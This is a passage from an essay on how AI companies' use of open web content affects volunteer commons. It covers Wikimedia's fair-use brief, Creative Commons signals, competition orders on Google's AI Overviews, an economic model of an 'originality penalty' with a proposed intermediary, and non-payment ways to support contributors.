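The foundation took up this problem in October 2026 with a brief in *The New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft (Wright, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation Tries to Save Itself From Oblivion*). In the brief, it accepts that training can be fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the foundation also argues that a chatbot that fetches pages to answer a question must obey their licences.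 Wikipedia's licence requires credit. In early November the judge had not yet decided whether to accept the brief. The distinction between training and retrieval is sensible, because credit matters most when someone reading an answer could still click through to the source.

### Could contributors state their own terms?

Creative Commons has been working on "CC signals", a way for the holders of a collection to state, in machine-readable terms, what they want from AI developers in return for its use. The first draft, from June 2025, let them ask for credit, for money or practical help, for a contribution to the wider commons, or for the AI system to be open. By February 2026 the organisation said the approach was still evolving, and described broader limits on reuse, including a ban on particular harmful uses and a requirement that anyone who extracts facts from other people's work leave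 that knowledge available for others to extract.

Creative Commons argues that a commons needs shared rules, because people lose the "instinct to share" when anyone can take anything on any terms. The fall in uploads to Unsplash fits that argument. Creative Commons' signals also cost little, so a village history society could use them as easily as a newspaper. But they are requests, like robots.txt, and Creative Commons admits that it is hard to fully trust voluntary action. They may also reopen the dispute over whether a licence with such conditions is still open. On a shared site, the owner would probably choose the signal for all contributors.

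### Competition action against Google

Publishers had a particular problem with Google because it used pages collected for search in its AI answers, and refusing that use could mean losing visits from search. Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, was the first to act on this.

| Where | Latest step | What Google must do |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Order of June 3, 2026, with nine months to comply | Let publishers keep pages out of AI answers without a lower search ranking, credit sources with clear links, and give publishers data on how users engage with their content |
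| European Union | Investigation open since December 2025, and a complaint from five French publisher groups on October 29, 2026 | Nothing yet, though the case could end in binding changes or fines |
| France | A press association's request to the national regulator in August 2026 | Nothing yet, though the association wants Google to pay |
| Turkey | Interim order of October 8, 2026, announced on November 2, during a full investigation | Offer news publishers a similar choice, treat them equally and reflect the economic value of their content |

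Rijo (2026) reports the latest European complaint in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, and Stanciuc (2026) reports the French request in *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*. Rijo (2026) also reports the Turkish order in *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews*. The Turkish announcement gives no deadline or technical method.

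Google decided to extend its AI search opt-out worldwide, according to *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026). The European Commission then spent the summer asking publishers whether they would use it, according to *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Many sites have little reason to opt out of Google's AI summaries. Suppose ten sites explain how to remove a wine stain, and one opts out. Google can write its summary from the other nine, and the reader still gets an answer without clicking. The site that opted out also loses its link in the summary. Opting out helps only if enough sites do it together, or if the site has something nobody else can supply.

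The British rules cover smaller contributors than most remedies do. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, so a blogger gets the same control as the BBC. The controls work page by page, but the person who runs a site operates them, so someone who answers a question on a forum has no say. The CMA also expects the order to improve publishers' bargaining position, which won't help a blogger who has nobody to bargain with. It says it may introduce further measures on a "fair exchange of value" if needed. Turkey's order already covers value, but only for news publishers.

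### Why stronger rights might still underpay original work

If individual sites bargain badly, giving every creator a firm legal right to refuse wouldn't be enough to solve the problem, especially for original creators, according to Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) in *Market Design for AI*.

In their model, an AI company combines many people's work to estimate the best answer to a question. Each person's work is:

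sᵢ = X + εᵢ + βᵢη

X is the best answer, and εᵢ is the creator's own error, which shrinks as she puts in more effort. The term η is a bias or fashion that creators share, and βᵢ measures how closely she follows it. An original creator has a βᵢ near zero.

If the company can take work without paying, nobody in the model makes any effort. With strong property rights, it has to buy the work, but as the only buyer it sets the price. Suppose each unit of an original creator's effort adds $1 of value, and h units cost her 5 cents × h². The efficient amount is ten units, because an eleventh would cost more than it adds. But she will supply ten only at $1 a unit, which leaves the company no profit. The company earns the most by offering 50 cents a unit, and she then supplies five.

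| Arrangement | Units of effort | Company pays | Company's gain | Creator's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free use | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Property rights, company sets the price | 5 | $2.50 | $2.50 | $1.25 |
| Full price of $1 a unit | 10 | $10.00 | $0 | $5.00 |
| Intermediary that splits the gain equally | 10 | $7.50 | $2.50 | $2.50 |

Creators who follow the crowd come closer to their efficient effort than original creators do. Their work overlaps, so even the efficient amount of effort from each is small, and the company can't cut it much without losing most of the value. In a very large market of such creators, each makes 79 percent of the efficient effort, compared with 50 percent for an original creator. Dai and colleagues call this the originality penalty, meaning that original creators fall further short of their efficient effort, not that their work earns less per unit.

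Overlap between creators' work also weakens their bargaining position, because a buyer who gets one creator's work already has part of what the others are selling. The ten sites about wine stains have the same problem.

The gap can grow over time. As AI improves, imitative creators rely on it more and their work becomes more alike. More of that work is then worth little to the company, so the price stays too low to bring original creators back. If all the original creators leave, AI's accuracy reaches a limit that more imitative work cannot raise.

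Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that bargains for all creators, somewhat like the societies that collect royalties for songwriters. It pays each creator the full value of an extra unit of effort, then charges or pays a fixed amount that doesn't depend on effort. In the example, the creator receives $10 for ten units and pays back $2.50. The company gains as much as it did when it set the price, and the creator's gain doubles. When a market includes both original and imitative creators, some can receive a fixed payment instead of making one. Creators who add more to the joint gain get a larger share, which reverses the originality penalty.

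The argument against free use applies less well to volunteers. Its economic model assumes that creators work only for money from the AI company, so it predicts that they would produce nothing if use were free, yet volunteers write Wikipedia without pay. The model also counts only the work's value to the AI company, leaving out its value to people who read it directly. And it assumes a single buyer, whereas several AI companies competing for the same work would pay more.

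The intermediary also has to find out how original each person's work is and how much effort went into it, which Dai and colleagues accept is a central difficulty. They leave open whether creators would have to join, and think the scheme would probably need an exemption from competition law.

An intermediary could represent occasional contributors, but it couldn't pay them much. If AI companies paid $100 million for Stack Overflow's archive, that would be about $4 for each of its 24 million questions, to be split among the people who asked and answered it. Spending the money on moderators and servers might do more good.

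### Support that doesn't involve payment

**Publishing solutions from private chats.** After a chatbot helps someone fix a new problem, it could draft a short public answer for them to approve. In Sun's model, this could revive even a depleted archive if enough people did it. The tool would have to remove private details. In 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT users make shared conversations visible to search engines, then dropped the option after personal information turned up in search results. The tool should also attach a test that shows the fix works, or volunteers would have to check it. This would suit occasional contributors especially well, because it would take them only a minute. But AI companies have little reason to build it, since private chats give them data their competitors don't have.

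**Credit and reader counts.** The programmer writing a guide gave up on her second hour once she believed that half her 1,000 readers had left. If she knew they had only moved to a chatbot that used her guide, she would break even again. The CMA's order requires Google to give publishers data on engagement, and a forum could pass this on to each author, for example by telling her that AI answers had shown her post to 400 people. Experiments on recognition had mixed results, but counts are easy enough to try. The data requirement covers only AI features in Google's search, so Google could still withhold this data for its Gemini assistant, as could other companies for their chatbots.

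Public funding is the usual answer to free-riding, because nobody can opt out of taxes and the work can stay free to everyone. In 2022, Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund began paying for work on open-source software, including curl. Grants fit software well, since a few thousand people write most of the valuable code and a fund can find them. They fit an encyclopedia less well, because nobody would apply for a grant to write one paragraph. Public money would help these small contributors only indirectly, by paying for servers and better checking tools. Governments would also have to avoid influencing what the encyclopedia contains.

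Sites could protect volunteers' time without setting a high barrier to entry for every newcomer. They could, for example, limit each new contributor to one submission awaiting review. Suppose a site receives one item each from 60 honest newcomers and 30 each from three spammers. The limit cuts the queue from 150 items to 63, and every honest newcomer's item still gets reviewed. Spammers can open new accounts, as the curl project found, so the limit works only if accounts are hard to get in bulk. A public library or professional society could vouch that a newcomer is a real person without revealing the person's name. A moderator could then judge the retired engineer's first edit by its content rather than by how much her prose resembled a chatbot's. Sites would still have to keep the ordinary queue for people without such an institution nearby.
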